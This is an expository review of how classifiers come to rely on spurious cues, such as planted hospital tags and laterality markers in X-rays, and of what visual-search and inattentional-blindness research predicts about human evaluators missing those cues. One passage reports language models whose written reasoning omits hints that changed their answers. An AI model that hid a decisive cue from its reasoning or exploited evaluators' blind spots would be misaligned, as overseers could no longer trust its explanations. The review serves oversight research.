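# Predicting which cues a model relies on that human evaluators will fail to notice

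## What does it mean for a model to rely on a cue and for an evaluator to miss it?

Machine-learning models often base their outputs on properties of the input that the people checking them do not notice. The property can be a tag in the corner of an X-ray, a faint blur behind a dog, or a word that happens to occur more often in one class of sentences than in another. Computer scientists study which properties models respond to and how to explain this. Psychologists who work on visual search have measured which features of a scene people detect at once and which they find only by looking item by item. Those measurements might help predict which properties an evaluator is likely to miss, where an evaluator is anyone who judges a model from its outputs or from explanations of them.

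Radiologists judge how mature a child's skeleton is from an X-ray of the hand. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to do the same, using 12,282 X-rays in five classes that run from infancy to after puberty. For some of the networks, they first pasted a tag reading "MGH", the mark of a hospital, onto every image in the pre-puberty class. Those networks learned to rely on the tag, so they will usually classify a seventeen-year-old's X-ray as pre-puberty if it has the tag, whatever the bones look like.

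Suppose a hospital asks an engineer whether to deploy one of these networks, and nobody has told her about the tag. If her test images come from the same source as the training images, they will contain the tag too, and the network will score well for the wrong reason. Adebayo and colleagues imagine an engineer in the same position with a model that detects knee arthritis.

### Showing that a model relies on a cue

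A cue is any property of an input that can carry information about the answer, such as the shape of the wrist or the tag. A model relies on a cue if changing the cue alone changes the output. A cue is spurious if it predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. The word "brilliant" in a film review predicts a favourable verdict but is not spurious, because praise is what the task is about. A hospital's initials are spurious because they have nothing to do with a child's age. Recognising that takes some medical knowledge, and Adebayo and colleagues accept that only domain expertise can ultimately settle which signals are spurious.

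Papers use the word "spurious" differently. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for image classifiers, calls a correlated feature "spurious" only if the classifier treats it as a sign of the class, so its definition includes reliance. It is safer to define spuriousness and reliance separately, because a spurious cue can be present in the training data without any model using it.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a large collection of sentence pairs, each labelled according to whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but this doesn't show that a model trained on the data uses the word. The combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second had a far stronger association, with an odds ratio of 10.01, yet neither of the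 two language models tested, BERT and RoBERTa, relied on it. BERT relied on nine of the ten cues examined and RoBERTa on six, although both had learned from the same data. Dataset statistics can therefore identify candidate cues, but finding out which ones a given model uses requires intervening on each cue and observing the output.

For the hospital tag the intervention is simple. Take X-rays without the tag, add it, and count how often the answer moves to the class that the tag accompanied in training. Adebayo and colleagues call the result the spurious score. Write f(x) for the class that the network assigns to image x, x + c for the same image with cue c added, and j for the class associated with the cue. Then, over images that lack the cue,

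S(c, j) = P[ f(x + c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ]

The condition after the bar restricts the count to images that the network does not already place in class j. In an invented example, an engineer has 125 untagged X-rays, and the network puts 25 of them in the pre-puberty class. She adds the tag to the other 100, and 90 switch to "pre-puberty", so the score is 90/100 = 0.90. A second network, trained on clean images, also starts with 25 in the pre-puberty class, but only 4 of the other 100 switch, so its score is 0.04. If she had counted all 125 images, the second network would have scored (25 + 4)/125 = 0.23 and looked mildly dependent on the tag, even though it had already put 25 of those 29 images in the class before the tag was added.

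Adebayo and colleagues call a network "spurious" if its score exceeds 0.85 and "normal" if its score stays below 0.1 for every class and every cue they planted (the tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background). A network that scores 0.5 is neither, although a tag flips half of its eligible answers. The cut-offs clearly separate the two groups for experiments, but reliance comes in degrees, and deployed networks may fall between them.

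Pasting a tag also covers whatever was in that corner, so any patch might have disturbed the network. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020) addressed this concern with a cue that nobody had planted. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the manner of several published systems, with positive X-rays from an online collection and negative ones from a single American hospital, so any systematic difference between the two sources revealed the label. One such difference was the style of the laterality markers, the small letters that tell left from right. When they swapped markers between a positive and a negative image, a marker of the kind more common among positives raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the opposite swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Measuring odds also let them detect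 shifts too small to flip an answer, which the spurious score ignores.

Text is harder to edit cleanly. Removing a "never" from a sentence without changing what the sentence implies usually requires rewording it, which changes other properties too. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that their edits cannot hold everything else fixed. When several cues occurred together, the edits removed them all at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one cue contributes.

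All of these tests need someone who already suspects the cue. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth et al., 2021) describes a cancer centre that stamps the time in the corner of its X-rays. Anyone who knows about the stamp can compare the model's predictions with and without it, but for almost any real dataset nobody can foresee every such artefact. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting the cue themselves. To make certain that the model relies on it, Zhou and colleagues reassign the two labels at random, so that the original content of the images predicts nothing, and then add a watermark to every image that now has a particular label. A network that classifies new images much better than chance must be using the watermark. The engineer with the bone-age network did not plant the tag, so although she could easily test it, she would first have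 to think of it.

### What the evaluator has to go on

Until then, she has to notice the cue herself, and what she can notice depends on the material she sees. Evaluators commonly work from some mixture of the following.

- Input-output pairs are the inputs together with the model's answers. The engineer would see the tag on some of the X-rays, but only its repetition across images would connect it with the answer "pre-puberty".
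- An attribution map is a heatmap that scores how much each part of an input contributed to the output. One simple version computes how strongly the score for a class would respond to a small change in each pixel. To catch the tag this way, the engineer needs a map for a tagged image and for the pre-puberty class.
- A concept score measures how sensitive the model's score for a class is to a property that the evaluator has illustrated with example images. For bone age, Adebayo and colleagues supplied examples of the wrist, the forearm bones and the finger joints. The tag receives a score only if someone thinks of collecting tagged images.
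- Influential training examples are the training images whose removal would most change the model's error on a given test image. The engineer would have to pick a tagged X-ray and then notice that the top-ranked training images carry the tag too.
- A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of an input that shows what would have to change for the model to answer differently. DeGrave and colleagues had a second kind of network redraw negative X-rays as positive ones, and it often added or removed laterality markers as well as changing the lungs.
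- Written reasoning is the text that many language models produce on the way to an answer. It may leave out the cue that decided the matter: when Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, slipped hints towards wrong answers into multiple-choice questions, 12 models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% and 89.9% of the cases where it had changed their answer.

Researchers disagree about whether an omission of that last sort makes the reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The dispute changes little for an evaluator who has only the text, because she cannot find a hint that the text omits.

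### Four steps of noticing

To detect the reliance from any of this material, the engineer has to see the cue, attend to it, link it to the model's outputs and judge it a problem. If she fails at any one of these steps, she misses the reliance.

Seeing depends on whether the cue is perceptible in the material on the evaluator's screen. The tag is perceptible, but the background blur is much less so, and Adebayo and colleagues class it as a non-visible signal. The cue must be judged as displayed, which may differ from how it appears in the original input. A heatmap can put a bright patch over a property too faint to spot in the image itself, or only a faint, diffuse highlight over one that was easy to see.

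An evaluator who could read a tag in the corner of a hand X-ray may still not attend to it because she is studying the growth plates of the fingers. Even if she reads the tag, she still has to link it to the model's answer. Hospital X-rays are full of letters and markers, so the tag will seem ordinary unless she notices that it appears with only one answer. If she has only input-output pairs, she has to compare many images to discover this, whereas a good attribution map shows her most of the connection by highlighting the tag.

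The evaluator must also judge whether the cue is spurious, and evaluators can differ on what that means. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the term. Very few papers relied on the statistical definition, that the correlation is not causal. Researchers instead objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, would not hold on new data, would not have been used by a person, or could cause harm. Bell and Wang apply these tests to a pneumonia model that had learned to use a metal token in the corner of chest X-rays, which arguably fails all four. Other cues pass some of these tests and fail others. DeGrave and colleagues found that their COVID-19 networks used the position of the patient's body in the frame, and that this difference carried over from one of their datasets to the other.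 An evaluator who cares mainly about performance on new data might notice this cue, understand how the network uses it, and still accept it.

Earlier work has divided the task in this way. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, review work in which Harold Kundel and colleagues tracked the eyes of clinicians looking for lung nodules. The clinicians had looked at most of the nodules they missed. In about 30% of the misses they never looked at the nodule, in 25% they looked at it briefly, and in 45% they kept looking at it or came back to it. For AI systems, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, require that the relevant information be available to the overseer and that she detect it and interpret it correctly.

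Neither scheme has a separate step for linking the cue to the model's answers. The nodule study doesn't need one, because a nodule matters in itself and the clinician knows what one looks like. A hospital tag looks innocuous until someone connects it with the model's answers. Gaube and colleagues would presumably count that connection as part of interpretation, but it should be a separate step, because an evaluator who misses it may never ask whether the cue is acceptable.

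An evaluator can also reject a model without identifying the cue it relies on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from other hospitals, the networks lost half of their predictive performance. A drop of that size is reason enough to stop a deployment, even though it doesn't show what is wrong. But accuracy won't drop if the shortcut works equally well in the new hospital, as body position may.

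Research on visual search is directly relevant to seeing and attending, but much less so to linking and judging. The chance of detecting a reliance through its cue is the product of the chances of passing each step, given success at the earlier ones. With invented figures of 0.95 for seeing, 0.8 for attending, 0.3 for linking and 0.9 for judging, the product is about 0.21, so the engineer would probably look straight at the tag but still miss the reliance about four times out of five. If the chance of attending were instead 0.05, the total could not exceed 0.05, however skilled the engineer was at the later steps. Search measurements can therefore set an upper limit on detection. They should be best at identifying cues that evaluators will almost certainly miss, and much less reliable for predicting that an obvious cue will lead anyone to the reliance. How well they predict detection overall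 depends on the steps at which evaluators actually fail.

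## Which features do people detect at once, and which must they search for?

An evaluator cannot study every part of an image at once, so whether she notices a hospital tag depends partly on how easily the tag attracts her attention. Psychologists measure this with visual search experiments. A participant looks for a target, such as a red letter, among other items called distractors, then presses one of two keys to report whether it is there. The experimenter varies the number of items and records how long each answer takes.

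### Search slopes

Response times usually rise in a roughly straight line as the experimenter adds items, so two numbers describe the result:

response time = a + b × N

Here N is the number of items in the display. The constant a is the time that doesn't depend on N, such as the time to press the key. The search slope b is the extra time for each added item, in milliseconds. If b is close to zero, people find the target about as quickly among thirty items as among five, and psychologists say that the target pops out.

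Treisman and Gelade (1980), in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention*, scattered brown Ts and green Xs over white cards, with 1, 5, 15 or 30 letters on each. In some sessions, their six participants looked for a green T, which shared its colour with the Xs and its shape with the brown Ts, so only the combination of colour and shape identified it. In other sessions, they looked for a target that was either a blue letter or an S, so its colour or shape differed from that of every other letter.

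When the target was present, each additional letter added 28.7 ms to the search for the green T but only 3.1 ms to the search for the blue letter or the S. Based on the fitted lines, people took about 540 ms to find either the green T on a card with five letters or the blue letter or the S on a card with thirty. When the card held just one letter, people responded to the green T at least as fast as to the other targets, so the green T was no harder to recognize on its own.

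*Guided Search 6.0* (Wolfe, 2021) gives slopes for several other tasks. The table lists them alongside Treisman and Gelade's, in milliseconds per item.

| Search | Target present | Target absent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| An odd item that differs in one obvious feature | about 1 | about 1 | Wolfe |
| A blue letter or an S among brown Ts and green Xs | 3.1 | 25.1 | Treisman and Gelade |
| A red O among green Os and red Ns | 20.5 | 39.5 | Treisman and Gelade |
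| A green T among brown Ts and green Xs | 28.7 | 67.1 | Treisman and Gelade |
| A digital 2 among digital 5s | 43 | 95 | Wolfe |
| A green T among green Xs and blue Ts, in very similar inks | 55.1 | 92.4 | Treisman and Gelade |
| A target that people must look at directly to recognise | about 150 | about 300 | Wolfe |

A digital 2 and a digital 5 have the same strokes in a different arrangement, so no single feature tells them apart. The figures in the last row are illustrative and apply when items are so small or crowded that people have to look straight at each one, which they can do for only three or four items per second.

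In most rows the slope is about twice as steep when the target is absent. One would expect this if people check items one at a time and stop when they find the target. Suppose each check takes s milliseconds. If there is no target, people have to check all N items, which takes sN. If there is a target, it is equally likely to be the first item they check, the second, and so on up to the last, so the average number of checks is

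(1 + 2 + … + N) / N = (N + 1) / 2

The slope is then s/2 when the target is present and s when it is absent. At 60 ms per item, roughly the rate Treisman and Gelade estimated, checking a display of thirty items would take 930 ms on average if it contained a target and 1,800 ms if it didn't.

Wolfe reports that most measured ratios lie between two and three, and the ratio for the green T was 2.3. He explains that people forget some of the items they have already rejected. Someone who remembered none of them would need N selections on average to find the target among N items, but well over 2N to check the whole display (about 29 selections for ten items). *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* reports that other researchers questioned whether people check every item before they answer "no". A ratio near two therefore fits an item-by-item search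 but doesn't prove that one took place.

### Feature integration theory

To explain why the green T was so much harder to find, Treisman and Gelade proposed that the visual system first registers simple features across the whole field at once, with separate dimensions for colour, orientation and direction of motion. At this stage it has registered something green and a T shape, but not that the two belong to the same letter. Joining them takes focused attention, which moves from one location to the next. On this account, people can detect a blue letter before they attend to it, however many letters surround it, but they find a green T only when their attention reaches it.

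So people can combine features wrongly when they have no time to attend. People who briefly see red vertical bars and green horizontal ones sometimes report a red horizontal bar that was not there. Psychologists call these errors illusory conjunctions.

Difficulty alone doesn't produce the straight-line rise in response times that Treisman and Gelade attributed to item-by-item checking. They tested this by having people search for a medium-sized ellipse among larger and smaller ones, so that the target resembled both kinds of distractor, just as the green T does. People took considerably longer to find the ellipse than to find the green T, yet their response times did not rise in a straight line with the number of ellipses. In another experiment, they made the colours and shapes of a conjunction harder to distinguish, and response times rose nearly three times as steeply with the number of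 items, but still in a straight line.

When searching for the harder conjunction, participants also missed 20.7% of the targets in displays of 36 letters and 5.9% in displays of 16, compared with an average of 2.2% in all the other displays. Treisman and Gelade had already dropped two people who could not keep their misses in the largest displays below 30%. Participants knew exactly what they were looking for and were trying not to make mistakes. If a steep slope goes with misses even under these conditions, it is at least a plausible warning sign that evaluators will miss a cue nobody has described to them.

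The strict division between features and conjunctions did not last. During the 1980s, several laboratories found conjunction searches that were much faster than the theory predicted. Wolfe and Utochkin's *What is a preattentive feature?* (2018) describes an experiment in which Howard Egeth and colleagues had people look for a particular letter among red and black ones. People who knew that the target was red could ignore the black letters, which cuts the slope roughly in half if half the letters are black. Colour can therefore narrow a search even when it isn't enough to identify the target. Treisman revised her theory to account for such results, and Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues built a different one around them.

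### Guided Search, step by step

Wolfe's theory, Guided Search, dates from 1989. It keeps Treisman's idea that recognising an object requires attention, and adds an account of how attention gets to the right place. In the sixth and current version, Wolfe distinguishes five sources of guidance.

- Bottom-up salience comes from the image. An item that differs enough from its neighbours attracts attention whatever the person is looking for.
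- Top-down guidance comes from the known features of the target. Someone looking for a banana can direct attention to things that are yellow and curved.
- Search history has an effect that people don't intend. They find a red target faster if the previous target was red too.
- Value works through learning. If red items have brought a reward, red items attract more attention later.
- Scene structure tells people where a target could be. They look for sheep on the ground and for a toothbrush near the bathroom sink.

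A weighted combination of all five produces a priority map, which represents how promising each location is. The map changes throughout the search. For instance, the influence of salience may be strong when an image first appears and then fade, which would help explain why people don't get stuck on a bright but irrelevant spot.

Attention selects the item at the highest point on the map, then moves on, about 20 times per second. Recognising an object takes longer, at least 150 ms, so the visual system must be working on several items at any moment. Wolfe compares this to a car wash, where cars enter one after another but several are inside at once. For each item, evidence builds up with some random variation until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not the target".

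Recognition also requires more detailed knowledge of the target than guidance does. "Yellow and curved" is enough to guide attention towards a banana, but recognizing one particular banana requires a fuller memory of it. Wolfe calls the simpler representation the guiding template and the more detailed one the target template.

If an item is a distractor, attention moves to the next peak. People remember perhaps the last four to six items they rejected and may return to earlier ones, so they can't rely on running out of items to know when to stop. Wolfe proposes that a separate signal builds up during the search and that people give up when it reaches a threshold. Each correct "no" lowers the threshold a little, which makes the next search shorter, and each miss raises it by much more. In his simulation, which aimed for 8% misses, a miss raised the threshold 12.5 times as much as a correct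 "no" lowered it.

The simulation used a single set of parameters to reproduce the slopes, the spread of response times and the errors of typical experiments. However, it had no priority map, because building one would have required models of early vision and scene understanding, and it covered only unguided searches, such as a T among Ls. It therefore supports Wolfe's account of selection and quitting, while the evidence for guidance comes from separate experiments on each source of guidance.

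The engineer checking a bone-age network has no guiding template for the tag because she doesn't know that it matters. She looks at the wrist and fingers because they are relevant to the task, and she probably ignores the corners because of how X-rays are usually laid out. Unless experience has taught her to check the markers, only the tag's salience can draw her attention to it. Most search experiments tell people what the target is, so their search slopes may well underestimate how hard this sort of cue is to find.

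### Which attributes guide attention

Only some visual properties can contribute to the priority map. *Visual Search* (Wolfe, 2023) cites a 2017 list by Wolfe and Todd Horowitz that grades candidate attributes by the evidence that they guide attention. The table lists some of these attributes.

| Does it guide attention? | Examples |
|---|---|
| Undoubtedly | colour, motion, orientation, size (including the fineness of a pattern) |
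| Probably | shape, curvature, closure, line endings, flicker, stereoscopic depth |
| Possibly | shading, glossiness, number, aspect ratio |
| Doubtful | novelty, the identity of a letter, familiarity |
| Probably not | blur, the way lines intersect, material, type of scene, semantic category (such as animal), one's own name |

The "undoubted" attributes have support from many experiments in several laboratories, whereas a "possible" one may rest on a single paper. The bottom row is also provisional, because a failure to find guidance may only mean that nobody has run the right experiment. Wolfe and Horowitz once classed conflict between the two eyes' images as doubtful, but moved it up to "possible" after better-controlled studies. Faces don't fit anywhere in the list. A face pops out among other objects, but researchers disagree about whether people respond to the face itself or to simpler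 features that faces have.

Blur and letter identity matter here because Adebayo and colleagues planted a blurred background and a tag with three letters on it. Their third cue was a pattern of stripes, which differs from its surroundings in orientation and fineness. Going by the list, the stripes should attract attention most easily and the blur least. The letters on the tag should not draw much attention, although its size or brightness might. This ranking is rough because the list grades attributes by how well they make one item stand out among others, and a blurred background fills most of an image, with no separate items to stand out from.

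Many attributes that fail to guide attention are still visible. Once people attend to two crossing lines, they can easily tell them from two lines that meet in a T, but a single crossing among many T-junctions does not attract their attention. Small differences in an attribute that does guide attention, such as orientation, can also fail to attract it. People can detect that a line is half a degree off vertical, but according to Wolfe it has to differ from its neighbours by roughly 10 to 15 degrees to draw attention. A visibility check can therefore show that an evaluator would see a cue if someone pointed it out, but not that she would find it unaided.

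Colour guides attention, but people may not be able to use every aspect of it. The light reaching the eye from an object depends on both the reflectance of its surface and what the light has passed through. *Perceiving surface reflectance requires attention* compares people's response times with the predictions of versions of a simplified Guided Search model in which either the reflectance or the resulting light is available before attention. As the title indicates, people needed attention to perceive reflectance.

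No single test identifies the attributes that guide attention. In one search that Wolfe and Utochkin describe, people find a black O among black Xs and white Os very efficiently, even though only the combination of luminance and shape sets it apart. They don't count "black O" as a feature, because luminance and shape are each distinctive enough here to guide attention by themselves. Under their definition, an attribute must guide attention and can't be broken down into simpler attributes that do. They also look for other signs, such as whether a region with the attribute stands out from its background at a glance, but these signs sometimes disagree.

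It is also unclear whether people can learn new guiding features. Two of Treisman and Gelade's participants searched for the green T through 13 blocks (1,664 trials), and their response times still rose linearly with the number of letters. Other groups have made slow conjunction searches efficient through practice, but their participants may only have learned to use colour and shape more effectively. Wolfe and Utochkin did find, in work involving more than 25,000 searches, that some of what people learned carried over from one type of stimulus to another. An experienced evaluator will probably know better where to look, but there is little reason to assume that she will ever notice blur at once.

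### The effect of the surroundings

Even colour fails to guide attention in some displays. In 1989 John Duncan and Glyn Humphreys set out two rules that explain much of the variation. Search gets harder as the target becomes more similar to the distractors, and as the distractors become less similar to one another. A red letter is easy to find among green ones, harder to find among orange ones, and harder still if the other letters come in many colours.

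The kind of variety among the distractors also matters. People quickly find an orange item among red ones or among yellow ones, but have more trouble when red and yellow are both present, because orange lies between them. Wolfe and Utochkin describe a similar effect with orientation, in a search for a line tilted 10 degrees to one side of vertical among lines tilted 50 degrees to either side. Rotating the whole display by 20 degrees keeps every angle between target and distractors the same but makes the search harder. The target is still the steepest line, but no longer the only steep one. Guidance seems to rely on coarse categories such as "steep", so measuring the physical difference in degrees would miss this effect.

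Whether a hospital tag stands out depends on what else is on the X-ray, so a prediction about the tag has to consider the whole image. The same white letters might stand out on an otherwise unmarked image but be hard to notice on one with a date, a patient number and a side marker in different sizes.

Researchers have turned parts of these rules into equations that predict search times, but there is no general formula yet. Wolfe warns that a rule that holds for one attribute may not hold for another, or even for the same attribute in a different task. For example, knowing the target's orientation usually helps people find it, but in some displays this knowledge makes the search less efficient.

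Swapping the target and the distractors can also change how hard the search is, even though the difference between them stays the same. People easily find a circle with a line through it among plain circles, but finding a plain circle among circles with lines takes longer the more circles there are. Treisman explained such search asymmetries by proposing that people detect the presence of a feature, such as the line, more easily than its absence.

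This could matter when the cue is something missing. Zhou and colleagues put a watermark on all the images with one label, so its absence was just as informative about the other label. An evaluator might notice the watermark, but its absence from the other images would be harder to notice.

A search asymmetry may have a cause other than the presence or absence of a feature, however. People find a moving item among stationary ones much more easily than a stationary item among moving ones. Wolfe and Utochkin relay vision scientist Ruth Rosenholtz's objection that in the classic version of this experiment, the moving distractors all moved in different random directions, while the stationary ones all behaved alike. The harder search therefore had more varied distractors, and by Duncan and Humphreys' rule, that alone would slow people down.

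A similar problem affects the claim that angry faces attract attention. People find an angry face among neutral ones faster than a neutral face among angry ones, but both searches are slow. If people take longer to move on from each angry face, a display full of them will take longer to search, even if anger doesn't guide attention. An asymmetry is better evidence for a guiding feature when the easier search is close to pop-out.

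### The features that deep networks learn

Deep neural networks that classify images typically learn several thousand features. Wolfe and Utochkin accept that these may be very similar to the features people use to recognise objects, but think they are unlikely to be the ones that guide human search. They don't test this directly, but it fits the other evidence in their review. A few coarse properties guide search, while recognition uses subtle differences in shape and texture that people may only register once they attend to the object. Training a network favours any feature that helps to separate the classes, whether or not it would attract a person's attention.

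People searching for any kind of animal tend to skip coins and flags but stop to check crumpled clothing, so some rough property of shape must be guiding them, though no one has defined it. Wolfe speculates that it might resemble the representation in a fairly early layer of an object-recognition network. Someone searching for a cow could use such a representation to rule out books and tyres, though perhaps not horses or bushes.

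If Wolfe and Utochkin are right, we can't tell how noticeable a cue is to people from how strongly a network responds to it. A network and a person might both be able to distinguish blurred backgrounds from sharp ones, but the person might never look for the difference.

### Is it really attention?

When Wolfe pooled search slopes (the increase in search time per added item) from a wide range of tasks, they formed one broad distribution with no gap. Feature integration theory divides targets into those that pop out and those that require a serial search, and two distinct kinds of search should produce two groups of slopes. The distribution could contain two overlapping groups, but no cut-off, such as the often-proposed 10 ms per item, separates them. Predictions of what evaluators will notice should therefore also be a matter of degree.

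The linear rise in response time with the number of items has other possible explanations too. Pashler (1987) found that in small displays, response times in conjunction searches rose at nearly the same rate whether or not the target was present. If people stopped searching when they found the target, the slope should be twice as steep when the target is absent. Checking every item even after finding the target could produce equal slopes, but it would not explain why people answered much faster when he added extra copies of the target. He proposed that people move from one large clump of items to the next and search everything within a clump at once. Wolfe now considers it fruitless to ask whether search is serial or parallel, since the car-wash process is both.

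Rosenholtz (2024) goes further in *Visual Attention in Crisis*, arguing that some traditional experiments on attention may actually have measured peripheral vision. People see fine detail only near the point they are looking at. Further out, neighbouring shapes also interfere with one another, an effect called crowding, so someone can read an isolated letter but not the same letter with others close around it.

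Rosenholtz and colleagues propose that peripheral vision keeps a statistical summary of each region, something like its texture, but loses the exact arrangement of the parts. A blue letter among brown and green ones changes this summary, but a green T hardly does, because the region already contains green letters and T shapes. People would therefore have to move their eyes to find the green T. The slope would reflect the information lost in peripheral vision, and explaining it would not require attention to bind features together. In a 2016 paper listed by Rosenholtz's laboratory, the Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, she and Chang report that another property of the display predicts search performance better than the presence of a unique basic feature.

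People can efficiently find a cube lit from one side among cubes lit from the other. Some researchers took this to mean that the visual system works out three-dimensional shape and lighting before people attend to the cubes. Another explanation is that the two kinds of cube may happen to produce different summaries in peripheral vision. In that case, the result is specific to those drawings, and shading may not guide attention in general.

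In reply, Wolfe points to displays in which peripheral vision should not be a problem because the letters are large, well spaced and close to where the person is looking. People can identify each letter without moving their eyes, but whether or not they move them, the time to find a T among Ls still rises by 20 to 40 ms per letter. Something other than poor peripheral acuity and crowding must therefore limit search. People may attend to the letters one at a time, but a model in which they process several at once with limited capacity could produce the same increase.

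In *Guided Search 6.0*, Wolfe accepts that crowding and distance from the point of gaze limit guidance, that these limits differ from one feature to another, and that hardly anyone has studied them. He and Rosenholtz disagree about how much the limits explain. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don't take it too seriously* (2025), one of many replies to Rosenholtz, rejects the word "crisis", arguing that a loose concept of attention has led to plenty of progress. This defends the concept but doesn't settle what causes any particular search slope.

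Both accounts imply that an evaluator will easily find a large patch of unusual colour and may overlook three small letters. They differ over whether isolating or enlarging the letters would help. If crowding is the obstacle, isolating the letters should make them much easier to notice. If the letters don't guide attention, the evaluator could still overlook them at a comfortable size. Until researchers settle this, a prediction should account for a cue's size, position and neighbours as well as the attribute that makes it different.

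### Search among realistic scenes

Most of this evidence comes from experiments in which people repeat the same search hundreds of times, looking for letters or lines on plain backgrounds. An ordinary photograph has no obvious set size, because nobody can say how many items a scene such as a kitchen contains. Wolfe describes his model as a model of laboratory search tasks and leaves extending it to everyday search for future work.

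Gaeun Son, Michael Mack and Dirk Bernhardt-Walther avoided the counting problem by making each item a whole scene. In their 2025 study, described in the Psychonomic Society's *Using generative AI to uncover how we attend to complex scene features*, they used the image-generating network StyleGAN to make pictures of rooms, adjusting the lighting and layout separately. Participants searched for a particular room in a display of several. Sometimes it was the only one with its lighting or its layout, and sometimes only the combination of the two identified it, as with the green T.

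No target popped out, since response times rose with the number of rooms even when the target was the only one of its kind. They rose less steeply when a single property identified the target than when people needed the combination of lighting and layout, so both properties helped narrow the search. This fits the continuum Wolfe describes better than it fits a strict division into pop-out and serial search.

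The experiment is also closer than most to what an evaluator does when she looks through a page of images a model has misclassified. Suppose the model relies on daylight, and most of the images show daylit rooms. She could probably pick those rooms out if told to, though each image would take her some time. Son and colleagues' participants had the advantage of knowing which room they were looking for.

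## Why do people miss things that are in plain view?

The engineer with the bone-age network isn't looking for a hospital tag, so she would have to notice it while thinking about something else. Psychologists study this situation by giving people a demanding task, adding something unexpected to the display, and asking afterwards whether anyone saw it. People often fail to report large objects in full view, which is called inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, people counted the basketball passes in a video while someone in a gorilla suit walked through the game. According to Wolfe (2022), about half of viewers don't report the gorilla, even when asked in several different ways, and are surprised to see it afterwards.

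### A gorilla in a CT scan

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment, published in 2013, in which Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search five chest CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of images, each showing a thin slice of the body, that radiologists scroll through. Several slices of the last scan contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. When the experimenters asked what they had noticed, 20 of the 24 radiologists did not report the gorilla, although eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked straight at it.

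People are also poor judges of what they have looked at. Wu and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people viewed a scene for three seconds, then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. Their clicks were no more accurate than when they guessed where someone else would have looked. An evaluator who says she checked the corners of every X-ray may be mistaken, and even if she did check them, she may not have noticed what was there.

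Radiologists have no professional reason to look for gorillas, so *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) used abnormalities that matter to their work. The researchers asked 50 radiologists, about half of them trainees, to click on every lung nodule in a series of scans. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a 9.1 cm breast mass, which was visible on 17 of the 66 slices. Thirty-three radiologists missed the mass and 15 missed the lymph nodes. Another 30 radiologists viewed the same scan with a checklist of possible findings that included both abnormalities. Only one missed the mass, and three missed the lymph nodes.

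So the mass was easy to see for anyone with a reason to consider it. But the second group may also have had more attention to spare, because they did not have to mark the scan's 11 nodules one by one.

Hults and colleagues report a similar contrast in ordinary clinical reading. Radiologists doing a routine read of MRI scans from 60 patients with known lesions missed the lesions in 21 patients (35%). Two others, who were told to look for that type of lesion, found none in an average of 4.5 patients (about 8%).

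The routine read is probably closer to the engineer's task, because she is supposed to look for problems but doesn't know which ones. Hults and colleagues might not call her failure inattentional blindness. They reserve the term for cases where the object is entirely unexpected and people can do their main task without detecting it. Someone watching for anything odd is already dividing her attention. By this standard, they find that most of the medical experiments don't clearly show inattentional blindness, although they do show that professionals miss important things. They have fewer reservations about the gorilla experiment than about most of the others, because it had only one unexpected object.

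Radiologists have searched both with and without a named target, and their results differed greatly. But they were looking for signs of disease in a patient, so the finding applies to people judging a model only by analogy.

### Resemblance to what people are looking for

People are more likely to notice an unexpected object if it looks like the things they are attending to. *How not to be Seen*, a 2001 paper by Steven Most and colleagues, tested this with shapes moving around a screen. In experiments of this type, people count how often some of the shapes bounce off the edges and ignore the rest, and at some point an extra object crosses the screen. According to Hults and colleagues, people who followed black shapes and ignored white ones noticed a dark grey object more often than a light grey one, and the reverse was true for people who followed the white shapes.

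In another version, the extra object was a red cross among black and white shapes, and about 30% of people missed it. Someone searching for a red item would find it at once, so a search slope near zero doesn't guarantee that people will notice an item they aren't looking for. Slopes may still rank cues correctly, with a red cross more noticeable than a faint blur, but we can't convert them directly into the chance that an evaluator will notice each cue.

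Whether an evaluator notices a cue depends on what she is looking for as well as what the cue looks like. Hults and colleagues suggest that radiologists searching for something light would be more likely to notice a light anomaly than a dark one. By the same reasoning, an engineer studying the growth plates of the fingers might notice an odd shadow on a bone but miss a tag that looks like the date and side markers she is ignoring.

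Whether people notice an object also depends on how demanding their task is and where the object appears. In one experiment in the same review, surgeons watched a video of an operation that contained two unexpected objects, a swab near the edge of the picture and a suture near the centre. Of the surgeons who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched. About 90% of both groups noticed the suture. Noticing one object may have prompted some surgeons to look for the other, but the result suggests that a demanding task is more likely to make people miss a cue near the edge of an image than one in the middle.

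### Do people who answer "no" see nothing?

Most of these experiments rely on people's own reports, and people may be reluctant to mention something they only half saw. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues investigated this in five online experiments with 25,000 participants, in *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (2025). In the first, participants saw a cross for a fifth of a second and judged which of its arms was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared to one side. Afterwards, 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. When told about the line and asked which side it had been on, 63.6% of this group answered correctly.

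Guessing would have given 50%. The result could mean that about 27% of these people knew the side and the rest guessed, or that many more had a faint impression. People who were confident that they had noticed nothing also did better than chance as a group.

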